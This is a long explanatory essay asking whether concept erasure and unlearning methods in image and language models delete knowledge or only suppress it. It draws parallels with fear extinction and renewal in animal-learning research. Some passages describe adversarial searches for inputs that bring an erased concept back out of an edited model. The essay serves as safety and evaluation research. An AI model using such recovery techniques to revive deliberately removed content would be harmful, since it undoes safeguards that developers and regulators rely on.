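# Does erasing a concept from a generative model delete it or only suppress it?

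## What concept erasure does, and what deletion would mean

Concept erasure edits a trained generative model, a program that produces images or text, so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as a painter's style or a kind of object. Unlearning, a closely related term used more often for language models, means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces the interest in unlearning to the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask a company to delete their data. A company can delete a row from a database, but a trained model doesn't store its data in rows, so the sure way to remove something is to train a new model on filtered data. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that one such retraining, of the image model Stable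 Diffusion, took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Editing the finished model takes far less computation.

Suppose a developer edits an image model to erase churches, and the edited model draws a town hall when asked for a church. (In *SuMa* (2025), which presents one erasure method, a model with garbage trucks erased similarly draws a semi-trailer truck.) The concept has been deleted if the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned, no longer contain the information about churches. It has been suppressed if the information is all still there but something stops it from reaching the picture. The town hall doesn't show which happened. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that an image model draws something coherent even in response to a meaningless string of letters, so it would produce a coherent picture of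 the wrong thing in either case.

Deletion and suppression may be equivalent for someone who only prompts the model, but the difference matters when someone has the weights and can keep training them, or when a law requires the data to be removed. Psychologists faced a very similar problem about a century ago with animals that had stopped responding to a signal, and they developed tests for a memory that no longer shows in behavior.

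### Weights, prompts and two kinds of model

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has billions of them. Training sets their values. For each example, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's output is, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, the weights are all that the model keeps of its training data. A prompt, the text a user types in, affects a single run and doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data, does change them, and most erasure methods are forms of fine-tuning.

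A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, the computer adds random noise to pictures, and the network learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, for example for 50 steps, subtracting some of the predicted noise each time until a picture is left. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model that most erasure researchers edit, does this on a compressed version of the image and decompresses the result at the end.

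The prompt enters the model through cross-attention layers. A separate network turns the words of the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings, and two tables of weights, $W_k$ and $W_v$, turn each embedding into a "key" and a "value". Every region of the half-finished image has a "query". Where a query matches the key for "church", the layer adds the value for "church" to that region. The remaining layers do not take the text as input, but they also store visual knowledge. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar car images, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, contributed car features to both.

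One more piece of machinery matters for erasure. At every step the program asks the network for two noise predictions, one with the prompt $c$ and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}(x_t,c,t) = \epsilon(x_t,t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon(x_t,t)], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$. The term in brackets is roughly what the word "church" adds to the picture. The formula, known as classifier-free guidance, adds more of it.

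A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. It stores a fact, such as a novelist's birthplace, by giving the right word a high probability after the right text, not by keeping an entry in a table. Many weights jointly produce that probability, and the same weights also serve other facts. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) identify this entanglement across millions or billions of weights as the key obstacle to removing anything specific.

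### How the main methods work

**Fine-tuning away from the concept.** ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, runs the guidance formula backwards and trains the result into the weights. A frozen copy of the original model makes the two noise predictions: call them $p_c$, with the prompt, and $p_0$, without it. A second copy, with weights $\theta$, receives the prompt and learns to predict

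$$p_{\theta} = p_0 - \eta\,(p_c - p_0),$$

so that the word "church" now pushes the image away from churches, with strength $\eta$. The procedure needs no pictures, only the name of the concept and 1,000 training steps. A variant called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and erases Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt names him. ESD-u changes the other layers, and takes some of Van Gogh out of other painters' styles as well. Gandikota and colleagues describe the concept as permanently removed from the weights. The training objective asks for less than that: it rewards a model for steering away from churches, and a model could do so while keeping everything it had learned about them.

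ESD had particular difficulty erasing churches. An image classifier recognised a church in 73.8% of the original model's pictures and in 54.2% after the edit. In some cases, the edit removed the crosses but left the building. For garbage trucks, the figure fell from 85.4% to 10.4%. *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models* (2026) reports the same difficulty in video and plausibly suggests that churches are harder to erase because they are recognisable from their silhouette, their facade and the whole scene, whereas a truck is one compact object.

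**Rewriting the layers that read the text.** UCE, short for Unified Concept Editing, involves no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, look for new tables $W$ in place of the old $W_k$ and $W_v$ that send each erased concept $c_i$ where some substitute $c_i^*$ used to go, and leave a list of preserved concepts $c_j$ where they were:

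$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \|Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2.$$

UCE calculates the new weights in a single step of matrix algebra (hence "closed-form" editing), which takes under a minute. After the edit, the name of the illustrator Kelly McKernan, for instance, means just "art". On the classifier test, church fell to 8.4%, a much better score than ESD's. But UCE changes only the weights that connect the prompt to the image. All the others are unchanged, including those that shape a building once the picture has started to look like one. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline.

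**Adversarially trained erasure.** A model that ignores the word "church" may still generate a church from an unusual input that nobody thought of. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) therefore searches for such inputs before making the final edit. In a stage called "search thoroughly enough", it repeatedly erases the concept and searches the embedding space for an input that brings it back, collecting the inputs it finds. It then fine-tunes the original model once, away from the whole collection, with an "anchor" concept in the objective to protect the model's other abilities. The weights change in much the same way as under ESD, but over a far wider range of inputs.

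**Gradient ascent** raises the model's loss on the data to be forgotten, which should undo the training that lowered it. Researchers apply it to both image and language models. It needs a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and usually a retain set, the data whose influence should stay. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the procedure has no natural stopping point. Even after the model has made a forbidden sentence very improbable, the push against that sentence remains just as strong, so the weights keep changing and the model soon produces gibberish on every subject. Ordinary training on the retain set at the same time slows the damage.

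**NPO.** Zhang and colleagues' own method, Negative Preference Optimization, puts a brake on gradient ascent. Write $r$ for the probability that the model under training gives a forget-set answer, divided by the probability the original model gave it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

and differentiating it shows that each example's push equals the gradient-ascent push times $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r=1$ and the factor is 1. With $\beta = 1$, by the time the answer has become ten times less probable, the factor has dropped to about 0.18. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero the brake disappears and plain gradient ascent returns. The change reaches all the weights open to training, but the formula looks only at the probability of the output. Once that is low the pressure eases off, whatever the weights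 may still contain.

**Subtracting a task vector.** Here the developer first makes the model *better* at the concept, by fine-tuning a copy on churches, and records how far each weight moved. The list of movements is the task vector. The developer then moves the original weights the opposite way:

$$\theta = \theta^{(0)} - \lambda\,(\theta' - \theta^{(0)}).$$

If a weight went from 0.50 to 0.54 in the church-trained copy, then with $\lambda = 1$ it becomes 0.46 in the edited model. The method relies on the simplifying assumption that subtracting the changes made by learning more about churches will make the model unlearn them, which may not hold because the model is very non-linear.

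Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes a language model's representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a text and passes to the next. It fine-tunes a few consecutive layers so that the representations of all texts on the unwanted subject end up near one fixed random vector. A second term in the loss keeps the representations of other texts close to those in the original model. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which counts RMU among the most widely used methods, explains that if every text on the unwanted subject reaches the same vector, the later layers cannot distinguish one question from another and must answer them all alike. The model would then fail to answer questions on the subject correctly, whether or not the later layers still held the answers.

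### Four standards of deletion

Researchers who report that a method "erases" a concept can mean very different things by it. From weak to strong, four standards are in play:

1. The model does not produce the concept when a user asks for it in ordinary words.
2. No input brings the concept out.
3. The model relearns the concept no faster than a model that never knew it.
4. No test can tell the model from a retrained model, one trained from scratch without the forget set.

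The classifier scores for church cover only ordinary requests. Srivatsan and colleagues distinguish ordinary erasure, which covers direct requests and simple paraphrases, from robust erasure, which also covers inputs that an adversary constructs, as text or directly as embeddings. One picture of a church would refute the claim that no input can make the edited model produce one, but no finite search could confirm it. Taken literally, the claim is also too strict, because a search with enough freedom over the embeddings can supply through the input information that the weights lack. A more sensible standard is that churches should be no easier to find in the edited model than in a model that never saw one.

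The relearning standard uses an old measure from the psychology of memory called savings, which is the share of training time saved when something once learned is learned again. If a model trained without churches needs 1,000 steps of fine-tuning to draw them and the erased model needs 100, the savings are 90%. The result depends heavily on the comparison model. An untrained network would be very slow because it would have to learn walls and windows first. A model that had seen temples and castles but no churches might learn quickly even with no leftover trace of churches. The fair comparison is therefore with a model retrained on everything except churches.

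That model is also the reference point in the formal definitions. Zhang and colleagues want the edited model to behave as if the forget set had never been in the training data, and Ren and colleagues define the task as minimising the distance between the edited model's output distribution and the retrained one's. Both definitions concern behaviour, but Liu describes a stricter notion, exact unlearning, which requires editing and retraining to produce the same distribution over models. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so even two retrainings on the same data produce different models. An edit that met this standard would also meet the other three in their comparative form, since every test would come out the same for both models.

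A model that fails to produce something may still differ from one that never learned it. A model retrained without any text about an author will probably give a fluent wrong answer when asked about that author, whereas a model that has undergone too much gradient ascent answers in gibberish. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the edited model first approaches the retrained one, then moves past it and diverges without bound. Such a model reveals nothing in response to ordinary questions, but it is easy to distinguish from one that was never trained on the data.

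The strongest standard, comparison with a model retrained without the forget set, has its own problems. For a concept like "church", the forget set is every image with a church in it, labelled or not. Gandikota and colleagues distinguish their task from data unlearning because a model may learn a visual concept from a large and unknown part of its data. Nobody knows in advance what the retrained model would do, either. Liu asks what a language model should take Joe Biden to be, if not a politician. Leaving a concept out of the data also does not guarantee that the model will lack it. In Liu's illustration, removing one point from a set that lies on a perfect line leaves the fitted line unchanged. For these reasons, full comparisons with retrained models mostly involve small networks or invented facts. In TOFU, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues use, the facts are the biographies of 200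 fictional authors.

### What a method intends and what it achieves

In their survey, Ren and colleagues sort the language-model methods by purpose. Removal-intended methods, such as gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, are meant to eliminate the knowledge, or the trace of training, from the model. Suppression-intended methods restrict the output, though the model may still encode the knowledge. These include RMU, training a model to answer "I don't know", and filters that block certain words at the output. Ren and colleagues think the purpose should match the use. A data-protection law may require removal, while a developer who wants a chatbot to avoid a dangerous subject may need only suppression.

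Classifying methods by their intention does not establish what they achieve, and Ren and colleagues ask whether the methods intended to remove a concept remove anything. We can answer this from a method's design in only a few cases. Some developers freeze the original weights and train a small add-on to the network, called a LoRA adapter. Whatever loss they train it with, the old knowledge is still in the frozen weights, and detaching the adapter restores the original model. When a method changes the weights themselves, as the other methods here do, we cannot tell from its design how much of the knowledge survived.

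Lu and colleagues make a related distinction between two mechanisms in image models. In "guidance-based avoidance", the edit redirects the model when the concept comes up, and the knowledge may remain. In "destruction-based removal", the edit makes the model unlikely to generate images of the concept whatever the prompt. A prompt for a church still steers the model towards churches, but the model produces the nearest thing it can draw. They classify methods by testing the edited models with a set of probes, which look for traces of the concept that ordinary prompts do not reveal. The categories are therefore empirical, and a new probe can move a method from one to the other.

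### Extinction in animals

After a rat hears a tone followed by a shock several times, it freezes at the tone alone. If the experimenter then repeatedly plays the tone without the shock, the freezing declines. This is called extinction, and an observer who saw only the last trials could easily conclude that the rat had lost what it had learned.

Ivan Pavlov, who studied conditioned responses in dogs, already thought otherwise. He believed that extinction leaves the original learning in place, according to Stockhorst and Antov (2016) in *Modulation of Fear Extinction by Stress, Stress Hormones and Estradiol*. On their account, the animal also learns that the tone now predicts no shock, and this new learning inhibits the response. Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann (2019), in *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, add that this makes the tone ambiguous, and the animal relies on context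 to choose between its two meanings.

The evidence for this view is that the response comes back. *Renewal* is its return when the context changes. If the rat learned the fear in box A and underwent extinction in box B, the freezing may return in box A (ABA renewal) or in a third box that is new to the rat (ABC renewal). Carpenter and colleagues also list virtual environments and the state of having had caffeine as contexts. *Spontaneous recovery* is the return of the response after time has passed. *Reinstatement* is its return after the animal receives the shock again without the tone. In *rapid reacquisition*, the experimenter pairs the tone and shock again, and the animal learns the fear faster than it did originally.

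A rat that has stopped freezing meets only the weakest of the four standards. Renewal tests whether some other input brings the response back, and rapid reacquisition tests relearning, measured by savings. The passage of time is harder to apply to networks, because their weights do not change while nobody uses them. Researchers can train a small network again from scratch without its forget set and compare the two versions, but they cannot produce the same rat without the shocks.

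In all of these effects, the original memory survives but is inhibited. Neuroscientists also study reconsolidation, in which a recalled memory becomes unstable for a short time before the brain stores it again. During that time, a drug or new learning may weaken or alter the memory itself.

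## What learning rules predict about erasing and inhibiting

When extinguished fear returns, we know that some of the original memory survived, but not how much. Estimating the amount requires a rule for what changes on each trial. Psychologists have had such a rule since 1972, and it differs only in its symbols from the rule that trains a simple neural network.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn only from surprise. Let $V$ be the strength with which a tone predicts a shock, and let $\lambda$ be what then happens: 1 for a shock, 0 for none. After each trial, $V$ changes by

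$$\Delta V = \alpha\beta(\lambda - V),$$

where $\alpha$ stands for how noticeable the tone is and $\beta$ for how fast the animal learns about this kind of outcome. The bracket is the prediction error. A rat that fully expects the shock has an error of zero and learns nothing more from receiving it. When several cues are present, the $V$ in the bracket is the sum of their strengths, so all of them learn from one shared error.

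A one-layer network multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get its prediction $V$. If the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda - V)^2 = \eta\,x_i\,(\lambda - V).$$

If $x_i$ is 1 for a cue that is present and 0 for one that is absent, and $\alpha\beta$ replaces $\eta$, the result is the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In 1981, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto noted that this was the same as the "delta rule", which the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had published in 1960 (Qiao 2025, *Attention as Conditioning*). The delta rule amounts to linear regression. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* explains that its weights settle near the least-squares solution, which one can also calculate directly. UCE,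 the closed-form erasure method, calculates the tables that connect the prompt to the image in this direct way. Most other erasure methods pass the error back through many non-linear layers, so for them the rule is only a guide.

Suppose a rat has learned the tone fully, so that $V = 1$, and $\alpha\beta = 0.3$. Each tone without a shock multiplies $V$ by 0.7, so after ten such trials $V = 0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$. Since $V$ is the only thing the rule stores about the tone, the memory is gone. There are also almost no savings, because bringing $V$ back up to 0.9 takes about 6.4 trials, compared with 6.5 for a rat that has never heard the tone. Real animals relearn faster than they first learned, so the one-cue version must be wrong about them. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, call the prediction that extinction is unlearning the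 model's main weakness.

The one-cue version also implies that history doesn't matter, so two rats with the same $V$ will learn alike. Large networks don't behave this way. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports training the language model Llama-3.2-3B on three types of response in six different orders, then making it unlearn one phrasing of an unsafe answer. Whether a paraphrase of that answer also became less probable depended on the order of the earlier training. A network's future learning also depends only on its present state, its weights, but there are billions of them, and two networks that answer alike can have different weights. Even an error-correcting rule can leave savings in a richer network. In *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, Vafidis and Rangel (2024) simulated neurons that feed back into one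 another and correct their errors locally, and the simulation reproduced both extinction and faster relearning afterwards.

### Adding the room

A rat in a conditioning box hears the tone, smells the box and feels the floor. In *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) argue that the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts pure unlearning only if you leave out background cues like the smell and the floor. They note that the original 1972 paper included such cues.

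The rat has learned to fear the tone elsewhere, and extinction takes place in a new room. We can treat the room as a second cue with the same learning rate as the tone, 0.3. On the first trial the prediction is $1 + 0 = 1$, no shock comes, and the error is −1. Both cues were present, so the strength of each drops by 0.3.

| Trials without shock | Tone | Room | Prediction in this room |
|---|---|---|---|
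| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.53 | −0.47 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

Learning stops when the sum reaches zero, with the tone at 0.5 and the room at −0.5. Outside the room, the tone still predicts the shock at half its former strength, an effect called renewal. The same update has erased half of the tone's association and turned the room into a safety signal, or conditioned inhibitor, that cancels the other half while the rat is there. The rule has no separate operations for erasing and inhibiting, and both happen because the two cues share one error.

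If the tone's strength changes at rate $a$ and the room's at rate $b$, the tone loses a share $a/(a+b)$ of its strength, and the room's inhibition offsets the rest. If the room is three times as noticeable as the tone, so that $b = 3a$, the tone stays at 0.75. Paskewitz and colleagues conclude that in exposure therapy, where patients meet what they fear in safety, the therapist should keep the treatment setting from becoming a safety signal, because learning absorbed by the setting doesn't reduce the fear itself. The same arithmetic may apply to erasure. If a developer erases churches using a single phrasing of the prompt, weights that respond to the phrasing can take up part of the correction.

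The example also shows how a relearning test could miss half a memory if run in the wrong room. In the extinction room, the combined prediction starts from zero, so a rat given the tone and shock there again learns exactly as slowly as an untrained rat. In a third room, the prediction starts from 0.5, and the rat needs about 30% fewer trials.

The rule needs some changes to fit real animals. Between tones the rat sits in the room alone, where the prediction is −0.5 and the outcome is 0. Under the original rule, this mismatch would slowly remove the room's inhibition, but animals don't show this. Paskewitz and colleagues stop the prediction from going below zero, on the ground that a rat can't expect less than no shock. They also let negative weights decay over time, which gives them an explanation of spontaneous recovery. If the room's weight fades from −0.5 to −0.2 in a month, the tone produces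 a response of 0.3 in the room where the fear had disappeared, because the room's inhibition has weakened while the tone's association with shock hasn't grown.

They also describe one form of renewal that the safety of the room can't explain. Experimenters extinguished two cues, each in its own room, and then presented each cue in the other's room. Both rooms were equally safe, so adding up the weights predicts no change, yet the animals with swapped rooms showed more fear. To explain this, the model needs a further input for each combination of cue and room.

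*A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse* (Rajagopal and Polk, 2024) models extinction as pure inhibition. Presenting the tone without the shock leaves the tone's weights unchanged. Instead, the room becomes linked to a separate group of "extinction" neurons that oppose the fear, and this link decays with time. This corresponds to $a = 0$, so the whole memory survives. The model also produces renewal and spontaneous recovery. The return of fear alone therefore doesn't show whether half the memory survived or all of it.

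### Latent-cause inference

In the rival account of Gershman and colleagues, the tone doesn't have a single strength. The animal sorts its experience into situations, each with a hidden "latent cause", and keeps a separate set of weights for each one. It updates those weights by the delta rule, but mainly for the cause it believes to be active. Its prediction is an average over causes,

$$V = \sum_k P(k)\,V_k,$$

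where $P(k)$ is the probability it gives to cause $k$. If the animal only ever infers one cause, the model is almost identical to Rescorla–Wagner.

The animal decides between causes by Bayes' rule, assuming that there are few causes and that each tends to persist for a while. Suppose the rat expects a shock after 80% of tones under the old cause and after 5% under a new one. A tone without a shock is then 4.75 times as likely under the new cause. Even if the rat starts by thinking the old cause is 16 times as likely, three such tones in a row make the new cause almost seven times as likely as the old one. From then on the rat is learning about a new, safe situation, and the old weight barely changes.

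Relapse requires no change in the weights. At the end of extinction, the rat may be 95% sure that it is in the safe situation, which gives a response of about 0.05. After a month, it may consider the safe and dangerous situations equally likely, and the response rises back to 0.5. A shock on its own is evidence that the dangerous situation has returned, which explains reinstatement. Among neural networks, a frozen model with a detachable LoRA adapter is closest to this arrangement, because the new learning is stored in separate weights.

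The two accounts differ on gradual extinction. A tone *with* a shock is 16 times as likely under the old cause, so an occasional shock keeps the rat believing that nothing fundamental has changed. The shock-free tones in between then weaken the old association itself, so less fear should return. In the tone-and-room example, by contrast, the schedule makes no difference. Every trial changes both cues by the same amount, so the tone stays exactly 1 above the room, and once their sum reaches zero the tone is at 0.5 whatever the order of the shocks.

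Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tried this with rats that had received three pairings of tone and shock. All the rats then heard 24 tones. The standard group got no shocks during these trials. The gradual group got increasingly rare shocks, on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, and the reversed group got the same number at increasing frequency, on trials 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15. When the rats later received two shocks without the tone, freezing rose from 13% at the end of extinction to 54% in the standard group and from 23% to 56% in the reversed group, but only from 26% to 32% in the gradual group. After 30 days without any shocks, the groups differed much less, with freezing at 28% in the standard group, 34% in the reversed group and 22% in the gradual group. A correction (2021) removed one rat that had no data for the 30-day test, which did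 not change the main finding.

The result supports the theory less than it seems to. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, report that the original model could not reproduce the difference between the gradual and reversed groups, whose schedules differ on only two trials. They had to add assumptions, for example that between sessions the rat forgets its uncertainty and settles on the most probable sequence of causes. Even with these additions, the model reproduces the order of the groups but not their freezing rates.

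Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, gradually weakened the shock over several days instead of making it rarer. This also reduced the return of fear, though often in only one of their two tests. The same weak shocks in scrambled order did not reduce it. But when extinction took place in a different room from the original learning, or three weeks after it, the effect reversed and more fear returned in the gradual groups. The specific model they were testing does not predict this reversal. A looser version of the theory is compatible with it, because it allows a change of surroundings to also make the animal infer a new situation.

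The evidence in people is thin. *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement* (Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues, 2015) found a benefit from gradual extinction among 31 participants who had learned to expect an air blast with a picture of a spider or scorpion. *The effect of gradual extinction training* couldn't determine whether the benefit extends to renewal, because the gradual group was still responding when extinction ended.

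### Conditioning inside a prompt

Some language models apply the Rescorla–Wagner rule literally, while they read. An attention layer builds up a temporary memory of the prompt, in which each token stores a value under a key. In "linear" attention this memory is a table of numbers, $S$, and the simplest version just adds each new pair to it. An architecture called DeltaNet first subtracts what the table already predicts:

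$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t^{\top}(v_t - k_t S_{t-1}).$$

Qiao shows by substitution that this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with the key as the tone, the value as the shock and the table as the associative strengths. Standard softmax attention keeps every token's key and value instead of such a table, and averages the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query.

These results concern learning within a prompt, so they do not show what happens when a developer edits weights. They are useful because the storage rule is known in advance, which lets researchers check whether the psychologists' tests can distinguish a memory that overwrites from one that keeps everything.

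Qiao compared the formulas on their own. Qiao also trained small models on a general association task, then tested them on conditioning experiments that were not in their training. An extinction trial presents the cue's key with a value of zero. A re-pairing trial pairs the cue with a new outcome.

| Rule | Response lost in extinction, formula | Response lost, trained one-layer model | Original association left after re-pairing, trained model |
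|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention (adds) | 0% | 0.3% | 69% |
| Linear attention with decay | 18% | at most 0.4% | 67% |
| DeltaNet (corrects errors) | 97% | 14% | 6.5% |
| Softmax (keeps every token) | 50% | 94% | 68% |

Softmax attention loses most of its response in extinction even though it keeps every original token, so a response can drop sharply while everything remains stored. The trained DeltaNet showed only weak extinction. Its response fell by 14%, compared with 9% when unrelated pairs replaced the extinction trials. Re-pairing gives clearer evidence that DeltaNet overwrites, as does relearning in the bare formula, where an extinguished cue was 1.06 times as strong as a fresh one after one new pairing. The one-cue arithmetic gives nearly the same ratio, 0.32 to 0.30.

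Qiao then tested for spontaneous recovery, using extra tokens to represent the passage of time. A two-layer DeltaNet at first seemed to show recovery, with a rise of 8.11%, but some test positions were later in the sequence than any used in training, and the model also tended somewhat to give the recent outcome for any cue. When Qiao used only positions covered in training and subtracted the response to a cue that had never appeared, the largest average rise across 60 models was 0.29%. In a later check with blank tokens as the filler, however, six DeltaNet models ended up about 12% above the control after strong extinction of a compound cue.

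The renewal test used one context token during learning and another during extinction, then brought back the first. The response of softmax attention returned by 38.8% in one-layer models and 43.8% in two-layer models. Of 21 models with error-correcting rules, 18 showed no renewal. This fits the idea that softmax attention renews because it still has the original tokens. However, the three exceptions were among the models that had extinguished most strongly, so some of the other 18 may have shown no renewal because they had extinguished too little. Qiao's measure also subtracts whatever the context contributes by simple addition. The rat with its tone at 0.5 and its room at −0.5 would therefore score zero, even though it gets half its fear back on leaving the room. The negative result rules out a memory tied to the particular pairing of cue and context, but it doesn't rule out inhibition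 by the context.

The models had at most two layers and worked on synthetic data. Qiao hasn't run the tests on large models that mix both kinds of attention, where the softmax layers might produce renewal on their own.

### Unlearning and human memory suppression

A few researchers explicitly compare unlearning with human memory. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, take their principle from what they call "blur + reinforce" in human memory. One term in their training objective reduces how much a model's output reveals about the data to be forgotten (the blurring), and another preserves the model's performance (the reinforcement). They cite Think/No-Think experiments, in which people see a cue and repeatedly hold back the associated memory, and directed forgetting, in which the experimenter tells people to forget something they have studied.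 Both procedures make the memory harder to retrieve later.

By the definitions used here, a memory that is harder to retrieve is suppressed. The comparison suits Xu and Strohmer's purpose well enough, because they want a guarantee that an auditor can check from the model's outputs and the original data, without a retrained model. But it gives no reason to think that the information has left the weights. Xu and Strohmer also cite retrieval followed by extinction, which is a closer parallel to deletion because it may alter the original memory.

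*Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (2025) argues that unlearning in large models should target knowledge rather than entries in a training set, because people forget knowledge and experiences. This argument concerns what to remove and leaves open whether a given edit removes it. *Position* (2026) objects to the loose use of "unlearning" for language models. It argues that making an output less likely is not a criterion of deletion, and uses the retrained model as its standard instead.

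### Where the comparison fails

Extinction and erasure are different procedures. Extinction has a fixed target, which is for the rat to expect no shock. Once it does, the error is zero and learning stops. ESD and RMU also train towards a fixed target, so they resemble extinction in this respect. Gradient ascent has no target. In the one-cue example, it reverses the sign of the original update, giving $\Delta V = -0.3\,(1 - V)$. If the tone's $V$ starts at 0.9, it passes zero within ten steps and reaches about −18 after twenty, whereas extinction would only bring it down to zero.

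Paskewitz and colleagues, like Rajagopal and Polk, explain spontaneous recovery by something that decays while the animal is away from the experiment. But nothing in a stored network decays over time. The nearest counterpart is further training on other material, which could weaken a block while leaving most of the knowledge it suppresses intact.

A network is also a much better experimental subject than a rat, because researchers can copy it. Each test of a rat's memory also teaches the rat something. In the 2013 gradual-extinction experiment, the rats heard four tones without shocks as a memory test the day after extinction, so they had received four more extinction trials before the 30-day test. Kennedy and colleagues needed a separate group of rats, usually eight, for each treatment, and individual rats vary. With a network, a researcher can run each test on a fresh copy of the same edited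 model and compare that copy with one saved before the edit.

Finally, researchers can inspect every number in a network. Qiao used this to find out why trained DeltaNets showed less *blocking* than the formula predicts. Blocking is the failure to learn about a new cue when another cue already predicts the outcome. On an index where 1 means that the new cue gains nothing, the formula gave about 0.96 and the model's output gave 0.08. Qiao recomputed the attention layer's outputs exactly and replaced the idealised quantities with the measured ones, one at a time. About half of the blocking disappeared because the model's representation of two cues together was not the sum of its representations of each. The rest of the drop came in the later steps that turn the layer's result into an output. This analysis, which neuroscientists can't do with a rat, was possible because the models were tiny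 and Qiao knew which quantities to look at. In a large image model, a researcher can read every weight just as easily and still not know which ones encode churches.

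## Recovery when the prompt or the context changes

Renewal, the return of an extinguished response in a new place, is the easiest of the psychologists' tests to apply to a network. The experimenter changes only what surrounds the signal and teaches the subject nothing new. For an image model, the surroundings are the other words in the prompt, the half-finished picture and the random noise the program adds as it draws. For a language model, they are the rest of the text.

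### Renewal in rats

After extinction in a second room, experimenters test the rats in either the original room (the ABA design) or a third room (ABC). Paskewitz and colleagues describe the usual ABA comparison, in which one group of rats changes rooms and another stays in the same room for conditioning, extinction and test.

An obvious weakness of ABA is that the rat is tested in the room where it received the shocks or food, so it may expect them there whatever signal it hears. A 1989 experiment by Bouton and Peck, which *SSCC TD* describes and then simulates, controlled for this. Two groups of rats heard a tone followed by food 40 times in room A. They then heard the tone 28 times without food, one group in room B and the other in room A. A third group began with the same number of tones and food deliveries in room A, but never together. These rats had as much reason as the others to expect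 food in room A, so if the room alone produced the response, they would show it too.

Bouton and Ricker (1994), in *Renewal of extinguished responding in a second context*, avoided the problem by running both conditioning and extinction in room A and testing the rats in room B. Fear of the room itself would work against renewal, because all the shocks had come in room A.

Sixteen rats first learned to press a lever for food in both rooms, one of which smelled of vinegar and the other of Vicks VapoRub. In room A the lights then went out for a minute at a time, 12 times over three days, and each dark minute ended in a shock. Frightened rats stop pressing, so Bouton and Ricker measured fear by the ratio

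$$\frac{x}{x+y},$$

where $x$ is the number of presses during the dark minute and $y$ the number in the minute before it. A score of 0.5 means no fear and 0 means that the rat stopped completely. The ratio also corrects for general nervousness, since a rat that presses only 10 times before the darkness and 10 times during it still scores 0.5.

On the last pairing the average score was 0.15, which means the rats were pressing at less than a fifth of their normal rate. After 32 dark minutes without a shock, the score did not differ significantly from 0.5. Bouton and Ricker then tested every rat in both rooms. The dark reduced their pressing significantly more in room B than in room A, from the first test trial on, whichever room came first. Before the lights went out, the rats had pressed at about the same rate in both rooms (37.6 presses in room A and 34.6 in room B), so room B by itself did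 not frighten them.

Two results from Bouton and Ricker suggest that renewal does not occur merely because sudden darkness is more startling in a room where it has never happened before. They found no such effect in an otherwise identical experiment without shocks. They also found renewal in 22 rats that had learned to expect food after a tone. Those rats responded by putting their noses into the food cup, which a startled rat would do less.

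Nobody ever shocked the rats in room B, so their fear must come from the 12 pairings in room A. Some record of those pairings therefore survived extinction, though how much is harder to say. If the darkness and the room had always gained and lost associative strength at equal rates, the Rescorla–Wagner rule would have raised both to 0.5 during conditioning and returned both to zero during extinction, so it would predict no renewal. The rule does predict renewal if the room loses its own association with shock during the long waits between trials. The darkness then has nearly all the associative strength when extinction starts, and about half of it survives, as in the earlier example with the tone.

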